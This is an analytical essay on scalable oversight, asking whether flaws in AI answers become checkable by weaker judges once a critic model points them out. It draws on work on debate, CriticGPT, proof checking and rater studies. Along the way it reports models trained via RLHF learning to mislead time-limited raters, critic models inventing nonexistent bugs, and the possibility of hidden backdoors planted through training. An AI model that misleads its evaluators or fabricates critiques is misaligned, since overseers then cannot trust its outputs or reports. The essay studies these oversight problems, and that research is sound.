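# Whether a flaw becomes checkable by a weaker judge once it is pointed out

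## The assumption that an error is easier to confirm than to find

Most of today's AI systems learn partly from human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. People can often rate work they could not have done themselves, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But they can only penalise the errors they notice, and they notice fewer as answers get longer and harder. One proposed remedy is to have another capable model read each answer and point out what is wrong with it. This assumes that a flaw which is hard to find is easy to confirm once it is pointed out.

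### Why ratings fail when raters miss errors

A missed error does more damage in training than in ordinary use. If a rater approves a program with a hidden bug, the approval becomes a reward, and the model learns to write more programs like it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model trained under careless raters may learn to give answers that look good but have systematic flaws that the raters' biases let through. This can happen without anyone intending it.

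Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the mechanism using three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and the automatic score that replaces their ratings during training. Training directly optimizes only the automatic score. If that score can rise without an increase in correctness, and human raters miss the same errors, people will approve more answers even though no more are correct. Wen and colleagues reported this pattern in small models. After the models were trained, evaluators with ten minutes per program approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but correctness hardly improved.

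That result is disputed. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributes much of it to bugs in the experimental code, which made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. The reviewers corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, so the mechanism is better supported than any estimate of its size.

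Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, a term with two definitions in circulation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use it to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Pointing out flaws might help with either problem, but saving a rater an hour of reading is different from helping the rater judge work beyond his or her understanding.

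Until early 2026, people at the labs mostly said that reviewers were short of time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that reviewers sometimes needed a model's help because transcripts were long and complex, not because the model was doing something fundamentally beyond them. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that people could still read and understand what models produced. His team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, despite working on them for much of 2025.

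### Judges, critics and debates

The *judge* is the person or model that must decide whether an answer is good, and it is less capable than the system that wrote the answer. A *critic* is a capable model, or sometimes a person, that looks for flaws in the answer and reports them to the judge. Each report is a *critique*, a claim that this answer has a particular flaw. A critique is true if the answer has that flaw and false otherwise, and the judge does not know in advance which it is.

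In *debate*, two models argue against each other in front of the judge. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers use consultancy as the comparison because a judge who does well after a debate might simply have benefited from hearing more explanation. Some researchers assign the sides, so a consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead let the critic read the proposed answer and decide whether to agree with it.

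Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that a critic model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* nevertheless finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The two statements are consistent if "protocol" means a procedure that ends in a verdict, such as debate, because a programmer can ignore a reviewer's comment.

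### Where the assumption comes from

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of training models to expose each other's flaws to a human judge. They ordered tasks by how hard they are to supervise. In the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate what the machine should do. In harder ones, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance, as with a robot's backflip. In still harder ones, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to detect, and for these they imagined a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in answers. Their central claim about debate was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

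Irving and colleagues thought a flaw could still be hard to judge after it had been named. In their example, two agents argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. A judge would probably accept that and rule Bali out. But the first agent then replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so the objection fails. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted the agents to exchange a series of replies, rather than have a single critique settle the matter.

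Their notation is useful for stating what a single critique is supposed to do. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q, answer x and objection y, with 1 meaning that the answer survives the objection. A good answer is one for which

H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y.

A judge working alone would have to search through all the objections. If a critic supplies one y for which H(q, x, y) = 0, the judge only has to evaluate H once. This helps only if H is quick to evaluate and gives the right result on that y. The formal model defines H as a fast algorithm, but whether a human judge can evaluate an objection quickly, and whether the result would be right, are both open questions.

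The same year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed more broadly, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean less labour, fewer insights, or something closer to computational complexity. For instance, no known method quickly finds a round trip that visits every point of an arbitrary network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. They named yes-or-no questions as an exception, because giving an answer takes one word, while evaluating it may take as much work as solving the problem. They thought that asking for an explanation as well would make evaluation easier again.

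Saunders and colleagues then stated the assumption for critiques, calling it a "key assumption" that "evaluating the assistance task is simpler than evaluating the 'base' task". Their example was that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". They asked their models whether an answer to a question contains a flaw and, separately, whether a critique of that answer identifies a real shortcoming. The assumption is that the second question is easier. Their labelers found more flaws in summaries with a model's help. But for a separate set of artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the researchers deliberately chose ones where critiques are easier to evaluate than answers, so we cannot learn from those tasks how common that situation is.

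Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the principle its fullest defence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He relied most on academic reviewing. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees reject most papers and so would agree fairly often by chance, and because two committees can agree when both have missed the same error.

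His exceptions are more relevant to critics. It is very hard to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog, even though encrypting such a picture is easy. An AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also left open whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write when it is too dangerous to run.

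In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Leike applied the principle to bugs. He said that if somebody tells him which input causes trouble and which line to look at, checking is much easier than finding the bug would have been. This is a short step from the general principle, because finding a flaw is itself work and the critique is its product. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) makes that step explicit by treating critique as a form of generation, and proposes that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the original answer.

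All of these formulations are comparative, though. A flaw can be far easier to confirm than to find and still be too hard for a particular judge to confirm in the time available. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled that more than once she had thought the OpenAI reviewer's comment on her own code was wrong, and that it took her an hour of digging to discover it was right. She already knew the code, so a rater with only ten minutes would likely have rejected a correct critique.

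### One bug, from answer to verdict

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives a small example from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to comment on code. The task was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution used startswith() to test whether the file's path begins with the directory's path. This looks fine on a quick read, since the path of every file in /safedir does begin that way.

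The critic commented that the test is insecure because users could get around it with symlinks or a similarly named directory. With that comment, the judge can ignore the rest of the program. For example, the directory /safedir_private is not inside /safedir, but its name begins with the same eight characters, so a check that compares only those characters lets its files through. The judge can create that directory, put a file in it and call the function. If the file opens, the flaw is real and the program does not do what the task required. Finding the flaw required thinking of directory names that the task never mentions, but confirming it takes a couple of minutes and no further insight.

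The remark about symlinks is harder to check. A symlink is a directory entry that points somewhere else, so a link inside /safedir can lead to a file outside it. A judge unfamiliar with symlinks has to learn this first, then work out whether the program follows links before it compares paths. The critic's suggested repair, the Python function os.path.commonpath, also compares only the text of paths. On its own, it would fix the similar-name flaw but not the symlink flaw, and a judge who took the advice without checking it wouldn't know that.

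### The argument as six premises

Written out in full, the case for using a critic looks like this:

1. The answer has a flaw.
2. The critic can locate the flaw.
3. The critic can state it as a bounded claim, one that the judge can consider without evaluating the whole answer.
4. The judge can follow the claim.
5. The judge accepts the claim if it is true and rejects it if it is false.
6. The judge can tell how much the flaw matters.

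Pointing out a flaw covers only premises 1 to 3. Someone can accept that models are excellent at finding and describing errors and still doubt that a weaker judge will reach the right verdict.

A critique may point to a flaw that doesn't exist. Saunders and colleagues had their model write a critique whether or not the answer was perfect, and McAleese and colleagues found that critics sometimes invent bugs. When the answer is sound, only the judge's ability to reject false critiques protects it. An answer may also be bad even if the critic reports no flaw, since the critic may have missed something or may have detected that the answer is poor without being able to say why. Trębacz and colleagues worry about programmers who treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

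Stating a flaw as a bounded claim usually means attaching evidence to it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes this evidence, which it calls a "witness", in its definition of a critique. Whether the judge can follow the claim then depends on what the judge already knows, as with the symlinks.

Premise 5 requires a judge both to accept true critiques and to reject false ones. A judge can meet the first requirement perfectly by believing every critique, or the second by believing none. For the argument to work, the judge must accept true critiques more often than false ones. Taking the critic's word does not achieve this unless the critic is already reliable. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped their model judges only where the judges treated its statements as claims to verify rather than as testimony to summarise.

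The size of the flaw matters because checking costs time. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a cost. Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right and takes an hour to verify, and a false alarm costs a further half-hour. If the bug would have cost five hours later on, the comment is worth 4 − 1 − 0.1 = 2.9 hours. If the bug would have cost half an hour, the comment is worth 0.4 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.7 hours, and the programmer would have been better off never seeing it, even though it is probably true.

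## What makes a pointed-out flaw checkable

A critique can be true but useless to the judge. "There is a bug somewhere in this program" is true of most long programs, but confirming it takes as much work as finding the bug. The judge needs the critique to point to something small enough to examine on its own.

### Witnesses, budgets and verdicts

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro and colleagues compare language models on mathematics that people may be unable to grade. They call a domain *witness-admitting* if its incorrect answers have witnesses, which are objects that certify an error and that somebody can verify using only a local excerpt of the answer. A witness might be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case or a wrong line of algebra. A reader who cannot confirm that a 50-page proof is right may still be able to tell whether one line follows from the line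 before.

Their *verifier* plays the judge's part. It is an agent V with a budget B and a procedure

Check_V(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved},

where w is the witness, q the question and a the answer. The budget is the time, tools and computation the judge may spend on one critique. "Unresolved" is the verdict for a judge who cannot settle the matter with reasonable confidence. Without it, such a judge would have to guess.

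Critiques come in three kinds. In an incorrectness claim, the critic says the answer contains a specific error. In an ill-posedness claim, the critic says the question is defective, for instance because it has two readings with different answers. If the verifier upholds this claim, the researchers discard the question and neither side wins. In an obscurity claim, the critic says nobody can verify the answer within the budget, because it skips an important step or leaves a symbol undefined. An upheld obscurity claim defeats an answer just as an upheld incorrectness claim does, so a correct answer can fail for being unreadable. That pushes the writer to explain more, which helps a weak judge. But specialists often omit steps that a student would find missing, and with a weak enough judge nearly every advanced answer would count as obscure.

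The verifier rejects a critique that gives the wrong diagnosis, even if the answer has some other error. For example, a critic who calls a proof circular loses if the proof's real fault is a missing case. The verifier also rejects complaints about trivia such as inconsistent notation. So a rejected critique doesn't mean that the answer is sound. If the answer's defender supplies a missing justification during the discussion, the verifier confirms the critique, because the justification was missing from the answer.

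An upheld error shows that the answer is wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if these critics find no error within their budget. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that their system found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed. The mistake was in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years.

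### Assuming that the judge is never fooled

Marro and colleagues require verifiers to be *sound*, meaning that they never uphold an invalid witness. This is a mild requirement for a computer running a test. But for a weak judge facing an expert critic, it is half of premise 5, which says that the judge accepts true critiques and rejects false ones. Because the definition assumes that the judge rejects false critiques, it will not persuade someone who doubts that weak judges can do so.

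The same definitions call a critique valid if the verifier upholds it. If "invalid" in the soundness requirement correspondingly meant "not upheld", every judge would be sound, even one who upholds everything. For the requirement to rule out any judge, whether the flaw is there must not depend on what the judge decides.

Soundness isn't enough by itself, either, since a judge who believes no critique also has it. A flaw has to be checkable in a stronger sense, relative to a particular judge and a particular budget:

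- some witness for the flaw would lead this judge to uphold the critique within the budget, and
- the judge would not uphold similar-looking witnesses for flaws that aren't there.

The second condition is easy to forget. A judge who cannot follow a proof may uphold a true critique because it sounds expert, and would then uphold a false one for the same reason. A correct verdict on the true critique is therefore very little evidence that the judge can check it. Marro and colleagues measured the reliability of weaker models as well as assuming it, by comparing their verdicts with those of human adjudicators.

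### A short refutation, and a flaw without one

Examples from logic are cleaner because nobody disputes whether a formula is true under given values. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to choose values so that every clause contains at least one true literal. No known method does this quickly for every formula.

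Saunders and colleagues used 3-SAT as one of their artificial tasks. In one example with nine variables, the answer set a and f to false and g to true, and the critique was that the clause

(¬g ∨ f ∨ a)

is not satisfied, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". To check this, the judge reads three literals. Since g is true, ¬g is false, and f and a are false as well. The clause fails, so the whole answer fails, whatever the other clauses say. This takes a few seconds and no knowledge beyond the meaning of "or" and "not".

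The critic hasn't saved the judge much work, though. The judge could have checked the whole formula the same way, which would take a few minutes for a hundred clauses. 3-SAT is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, so a judge who gets such a proof with the answer hardly needs a critic.

Suppose instead that the answer is "this formula is satisfiable", and that it is wrong. The flaw is that every assignment fails. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰, so a list naming one failed clause for each would be too long for anyone to read. Some unsatisfiable formulas do have short refutations. If a formula contains all eight clauses that combine x, y and z, each either negated or not, every way of setting x, y and z violates one of them, and the critic only has to point to those eight clauses. But if every unsatisfiable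 formula had a short refutation that was quick to check, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they are right, some wrong answers have no witness short enough for even a perfect critic to supply in a single message.

The opposite mistake, wrongly answering "unsatisfiable", is easy to expose because one satisfying assignment refutes it. Two wrong answers to the same question can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

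A judge can avoid the difficulty with "satisfiable" by requiring the assignment as well. The critic can then point to a clause that the assignment fails to satisfy or, if the answer came without an assignment, make an obscurity claim. This policy works less well for "unsatisfiable", because a correct answer may have no short proof and a judge who requires one will reject it.

### Answers with no recognisable critique

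Critics are most useful where the judge could not check the answer alone but could check each flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues describe such cases with an analogy from complexity theory, which they take over from Irving and colleagues. They compare the person to a computer that can only carry out quick calculations (in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input) and the model to a computer without limits. If people have to demonstrate the task, a model can learn to solve problems in P, the ones people could solve themselves. If people only rate answers, it can reach problems in NP. If people only have to recognise good critiques, it can go one step further, to questions of the form

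is there an answer x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every critique y?

H is the judge's quick verdict, as before, and 1 means that the answer survives. An answer is good if there is no critique of it that the judge would recognise as valid. Complexity theorists call this form Σ₂ (sigma-two), and longer exchanges, in which critics also criticise critiques, correspond to higher levels of the same hierarchy.

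A small example shows why the extra step matters. The task is to choose values for p and r so that the formula

(p ∨ s) ∧ (r ∨ ¬s ∨ t)

comes out true however somebody else then sets s and t (∧ means "and"). Suppose the answer is p true and r false. A critic replies with s true and t false. The judge evaluates the formula once and finds that the second clause fails, because r, ¬s and t are all false. If p and r are both true, no such reply exists and the answer is good. Now imagine that the other player controls 100 variables instead of two. Checking the answer without help could mean trying about 10³⁰ settings, but checking a critique still means trying one. Saunders and colleagues suggested problems of this type for experiments on debate, because a model can easily learn to recognise a good critique of an answer but not to tell whether an answer has one.

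In this setting, each wrong answer has a short witness that the judge evaluates without error. A human judge makes errors. Because an answer must hold up "for every critique", a judge who believes a single false critique will reject a good answer, whereas a bad answer is accepted only if the judge misses every true critique the critic raises. Suppose a judge wrongly upholds one false critique in twenty, and a critic raises fourteen unrelated false critiques of a sound answer. The probability that the judge accepts the answer is 0.95¹⁴, a little under one half. It will be lower still if the critic looks for the most persuasive objections.

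The analogy also assumes that the critic and the judge share a language. The critic's "s is true" means the same thing to both of them, whereas a comment about symlinks may mean nothing to a judge who has never heard of them. And complexity theory counts any polynomial-time calculation as quick, even one that could take a person a month.

Finally, H always returns a definite, correct verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that current oversight protocols assume a single person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly. In research, some subtasks will be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. One might be how much an experiment on one AI model tells us about whether a later model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). The paper still considers it useful to break up a hard question, as long as people can judge each part more reliably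 than the whole. This condition is weaker than the one H satisfies, and probably more realistic.

### Is verifying easier than generating?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued against the more general principle that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. He thinks people get this intuition from problems in NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so these problems are weak evidence that verifying is easier in general.

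His counterexample uses computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Generating such a program is trivial, but verification is impossible in general because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, replied in the comments with an analogy. If you ask for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, someone can easily make one that is 12 inches tall. If they bring you one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to decide whether it qualifies, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, you can send back a program if you can't see that it halts. On this view, the counterexample shows only that borderline cases are hard to verify, and you can refuse to accept them.

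Wentworth answered that this stops working when the supplier may be trying to fool you, because a bad case then won't look borderline. He took the halting example to show that a verifier must handle every possible input. He thought that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that secure software is easier to write than to verify.

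Christiano accepted the point about software, at least for programs that could have come from anywhere. He attributed it to the attacker's advantage, since the defender has to look everywhere for a weakness that the attacker can hide in one place. But he argued that the same principle usually makes a weakness easy to confirm once somebody correctly says where it is, and that people will have to make this kind of check if AI systems are helping with oversight. He asked for a different kind of counterexample, a vulnerability that remains really hard to verify after someone has claimed it is there. He had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

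Wentworth responded that we would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that people often cannot tell which lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's argument, though another commenter noted that juries could be unreliable for other reasons. Christiano replied that flaws that are hard but possible to recognise also count, so one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours, or a great deal of expertise to verify. In software, if the judge can't follow the explanation of a flaw, attacking the system and seeing whether the attack works can settle the matter.

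Arguments about who would win are hard to settle, but Christiano seems to have the stronger case for software, because a successful attack proves the flaw exists whether or not the judge understands it. It is less clear how far this applies to fields where nothing can be run. Even in software there are milder cases of what Christiano asked for, such as the hour Trębacz spent confirming a correct comment on her own code.

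Wentworth returned to this dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he calls it the source of most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI. He believes that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have no reason to do better, and he expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. He also places several other tasks outside NP: judging which fridge is best by the shopper's own long-term values, whether a medical paper's main result is right, and whether a large piece of C code from a contractor does what the customer wanted and has no security holes.

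Some replies objected that the fridge is a poor example because nobody can describe a procedure, even a very slow one, for finding what is "best by my own long-term values", so it isn't a problem in the mathematical sense. Another commenter divided work that is hard to verify into two groups. In the first, the reviewer knows he is unsure and can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. In the second, he feels sure but has overlooked something, which is the dangerous case. Sending back the unclear cases, as with the sand, doesn't help with the second group, but a critic might.

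### Checking an answer and checking one alleged error

Much of this dispute conflates checking an answer, which means establishing that nothing important is wrong with it, with checking one alleged error. Wentworth's examples are mostly about the first, while Christiano's best point is about the second. The difference matters for Wentworth's own cases. If the trouble with household goods is that buyers don't know what to pay attention to, a critic who tells them would remove a good part of it. A critic can show a customer that the contractor's code has a security hole by demonstrating the attack, but no number of such demonstrations would establish that the code has no holes left. A critic can also show that one fridge model is noisy at night, but the shopper still has to work out how much that matters to him.

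The two kinds of check can also differ greatly in how much work they take. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the addition of two 900-digit numbers as a task where checking the answer takes about as much work as producing it. Checking an alleged error in the sum is far quicker. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, the answer to 505579 + 900050 is given as 1505629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4. The judge adds the 5 and the 9 in that column to get 14 and sees that the two zeros in the column to the right cannot produce a carry, so the critique is correct. In a 900-digit sum, the judge would usually still need to check only two columns, and would have to look further only if the neighbouring column added up to exactly nine.

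Fact-checking a whole essay, another of that source's examples, may take longer than writing it, but looking up one allegedly wrong date may take a minute. A critic makes much less difference with a new diet ("eat only bison and broccoli"). Verifying that the diet is good for people in general would take years, and testing a critic's claim that it is harmful may also take years.

Sometimes an alleged error is harder to check than the finished answer. Anyone can test a four-digit combination on a lock. But if a critic says only that the second digit is wrong, and other digits may be wrong too, the judge would have to try all 1,000 combinations with that second digit to be certain. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a verifier that checks only completed outputs may give no information about which intermediate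 steps are good. In software repair, the paper's practical case, tests can pass or fail a finished patch, but an edit made halfway through is good as long as it can still lead to a working patch. A critique of an early design decision can therefore be hard to confirm, even when the final program will be easy to test.

Nie and colleagues tested this on mathematical proofs by having the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judge whole solutions to research-level problems and then single alleged errors in such solutions. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on alleged errors. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the items differ and a pool of alleged errors may contain many made-up ones that are easy to dismiss. A second result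 is more convincing because both methods had the same task of rejecting invalid solutions while losing at most 5% of the valid ones. Repeated votes on the whole solution rejected 35.9% of the invalid solutions, while having the model first propose errors and then judge each one rejected 58.0%.

A judge who confirms an error must still decide whether it is serious enough for the answer to fail. Nie and colleagues have the judge classify each alleged error as not real, minor or substantial, and only substantial errors count against the solution. They also ran their system, with stronger models, on 11 preprints from OpenAI that claimed to solve central problems in mathematics. Human experts confirmed that it had found mistakes in all 11, but the main conclusions held up after revision.

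### Witnesses for five kinds of flaw

A flaw can escape the judge in two ways, which Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, separate in a formula:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed).

If 20% of flaws are never shown to the judge, and the judge misses 10% of the rest, then 28% go undetected (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). A good witness shows the judge the flaw. How much the judge must then do depends on the kind of flaw, and the following list runs roughly from least to most.

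1. A failing test. The witness is an input, the output that the program should give, and a way to run it. The judge needs no understanding of the program, only agreement about the right output. If the task never settled what should happen for that input, the dispute is really about the question.

2. A contradiction. The witness is two passages side by side, either both from the answer or one from the answer and one from the question. If the question says "at most" and the solution assumes "at least", quoting both is enough. The judge doesn't need to know which of two conflicting claims is true, but does need to know that their terms mean the same thing in both places. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that a word can shift its meaning gradually over several steps, each of which looks acceptable.

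3. An unsupported step. The best witness is a counterexample, a case where everything before the step holds and its conclusion doesn't. Otherwise the critic can only quote the step and name the missing premise, and the judge must decide whether the premise was needed and whether it is obvious. Saldivar and Slivinski planted errors in 95 proofs and compared model judges who read each proof as a whole with judges who saw it rewritten so that every step had to state its justification. The rewriting raised detection of hidden premises from 62.5% to 90.6%, and of invented citations from 90% to 100%. It made no difference for theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. There the faulty step is already in plain view, and the judge has to know the theorem.

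4. An omission. The witness is a requirement, together with the claim that nothing in the answer meets it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a summary of a story's setting that fails to mention that the story takes place in a video game. The judge can find the game's name in the story and then read the three-sentence summary to see that it isn't there. In a 200-page answer the second part is no longer a local check, because the missing material could be anywhere. And if the question never stated the requirement, as when a treatment plan overlooks a rare drug interaction, the judge also has to know that it belongs there.

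5. A bad overall judgement. A report may get every fact right and still recommend the wrong policy because it gives too much weight to one consideration. No excerpt contains the mistake. The critic can offer a comparison with a similar case, or a consideration that deserved more weight, but to decide whether the conclusion is wrong the judge has to weigh everything again. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* names subjective evaluation among the domains that lack the structure its method needs.

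## Whether people catch more flaws when an AI points them out

Researchers have given AI critiques to people checking summaries, programs, scientific papers, court files and patient notes. Some counted the flaws people reported, some asked which critiques people preferred, and only a few checked whether people's final verdicts were correct. The difference matters because a judge who believes every critique will report more flaws and may be pleased with the critic, but will also reject many sound answers.

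### Summaries with hidden flaws

The earliest of these experiments dates from 2022 and used models far weaker than today's. Saunders and colleagues gave paid labelers a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and asked them to find as many different flaws in the summary as they could. Each summary came from a model, from a labeler doing an honest job, or from the same labeler deliberately hiding a flaw. For each source, one labeler looked for flaws alone, while another also saw eight critiques written by the same model, with duplicates removed, and could adopt them with a click. Each of the six conditions had a different labeler.

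Labelers with AI help reported about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions from the summary, but the number of serious flaws they reported also rose. The labelers edited only 15% of the AI critiques they adopted.

When labelers judged the model's own summaries, they found something wrong 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with the model's critiques. Their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The ratings don't show whether the critiques were right, which would make 5.6 too generous, or whether labelers were clicking on whatever the model offered, which would make 4.9 too harsh.

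The misleading summaries served as a control. The writer of each one recorded the flaw they had hidden and later checked whether other labelers had found it. The labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without. Each figure has a margin of about five points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. The writers also judged the labelers' other critiques, and accepted as valid 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without.

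So labelers did not become noticeably less careful, but because they reported more flaws, they also reported more invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from an average of 0.62 per summary to 0.96. Combined with those percentages, this implies that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. If the same thing happened with sound summaries, the help would have made labelers harsher on them without good reason.

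Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The model must have failed to mention some of these, and labelers may have passed over correct critiques of others. The 45% figure doesn't separate the two cases. Saunders and colleagues also saw signs that their models could detect flaws without stating them, which would add to the number of unmentioned flaws.

One result counts against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers. Two labelers comparing the same pair of answers agreed on the better one about 75% of the time, and the rate was about the same for pairs of critiques. This isn't decisive, because two critiques can both be true and people can reasonably differ about which is more helpful. Still, if critiques were much easier to judge, labelers would probably have agreed about them more often.

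The labelers had all the expertise they needed. The task took them about ten minutes, and everything relevant was in the passage. The model had also learned to write critiques from the same group of labelers, so it was unlikely to point out a flaw that none of them would have thought of, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge.

### Bugs in short programs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used harder material, programming tasks from ChatGPT's training data. Their judges were contractors who normally rate ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes writing a critique.

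Some of the bugs were natural mistakes that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught, so they were easier than average to spot. For the others, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, described it in writing, and checked that a critic model missed it at least once in three tries. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more serious.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on inserted bugs.

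The people making these comparisons could read a description of the known bug, which a judge would not normally have. They agreed well about whether a critique mentioned that bug, but less well about its other qualities, including whether it included a made-up problem. They often disagreed about which critique was better on ordinary code answers, where nobody had described a bug for them, and this is the situation in which a critic is supposed to help. That disagreement is consistent with the 75% agreement among the summary labelers.

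CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues print one example, a short encryption program with comments from CriticGPT. According to one comment, the program imports its encryption library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure library. According to another, the program throws away a tag that would show whether someone had altered the message. The researchers note that at least one of the comments is made up. They don't say which, and a reader who has never used the library can't tell from the comments alone.

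Contractors could often tell which comments were false, however. In one condition they started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They deleted quite a lot and seldom added any. The resulting critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. This is some of the better evidence for premise 5, that judges accept true critiques and reject false ones, because the contractors removed false comments without losing many true ones. The teams still reported more invented bugs than contractors working alone did.

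McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Raters without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. In the other 76% of those cases, the critique was wrong, raised a minor problem, or didn't convince the rater.

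The results so far cover only which flaws were found and which critiques were preferred. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict. For hard problems from programming competitions, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct. They were given a critique of each solution but couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers think their critic couldn't find the bugs. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about whether contractors could have confirmed those bugs once a better critic had pointed them out. A similar experiment with a current model would be much more informative.

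### Code review at work

At OpenAI, an AI critic reviews proposed code changes and comments on some of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that the programmer changed the code after 52.7% of these comments. The rate was 46% for comments on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 53% for comments on code written by people.

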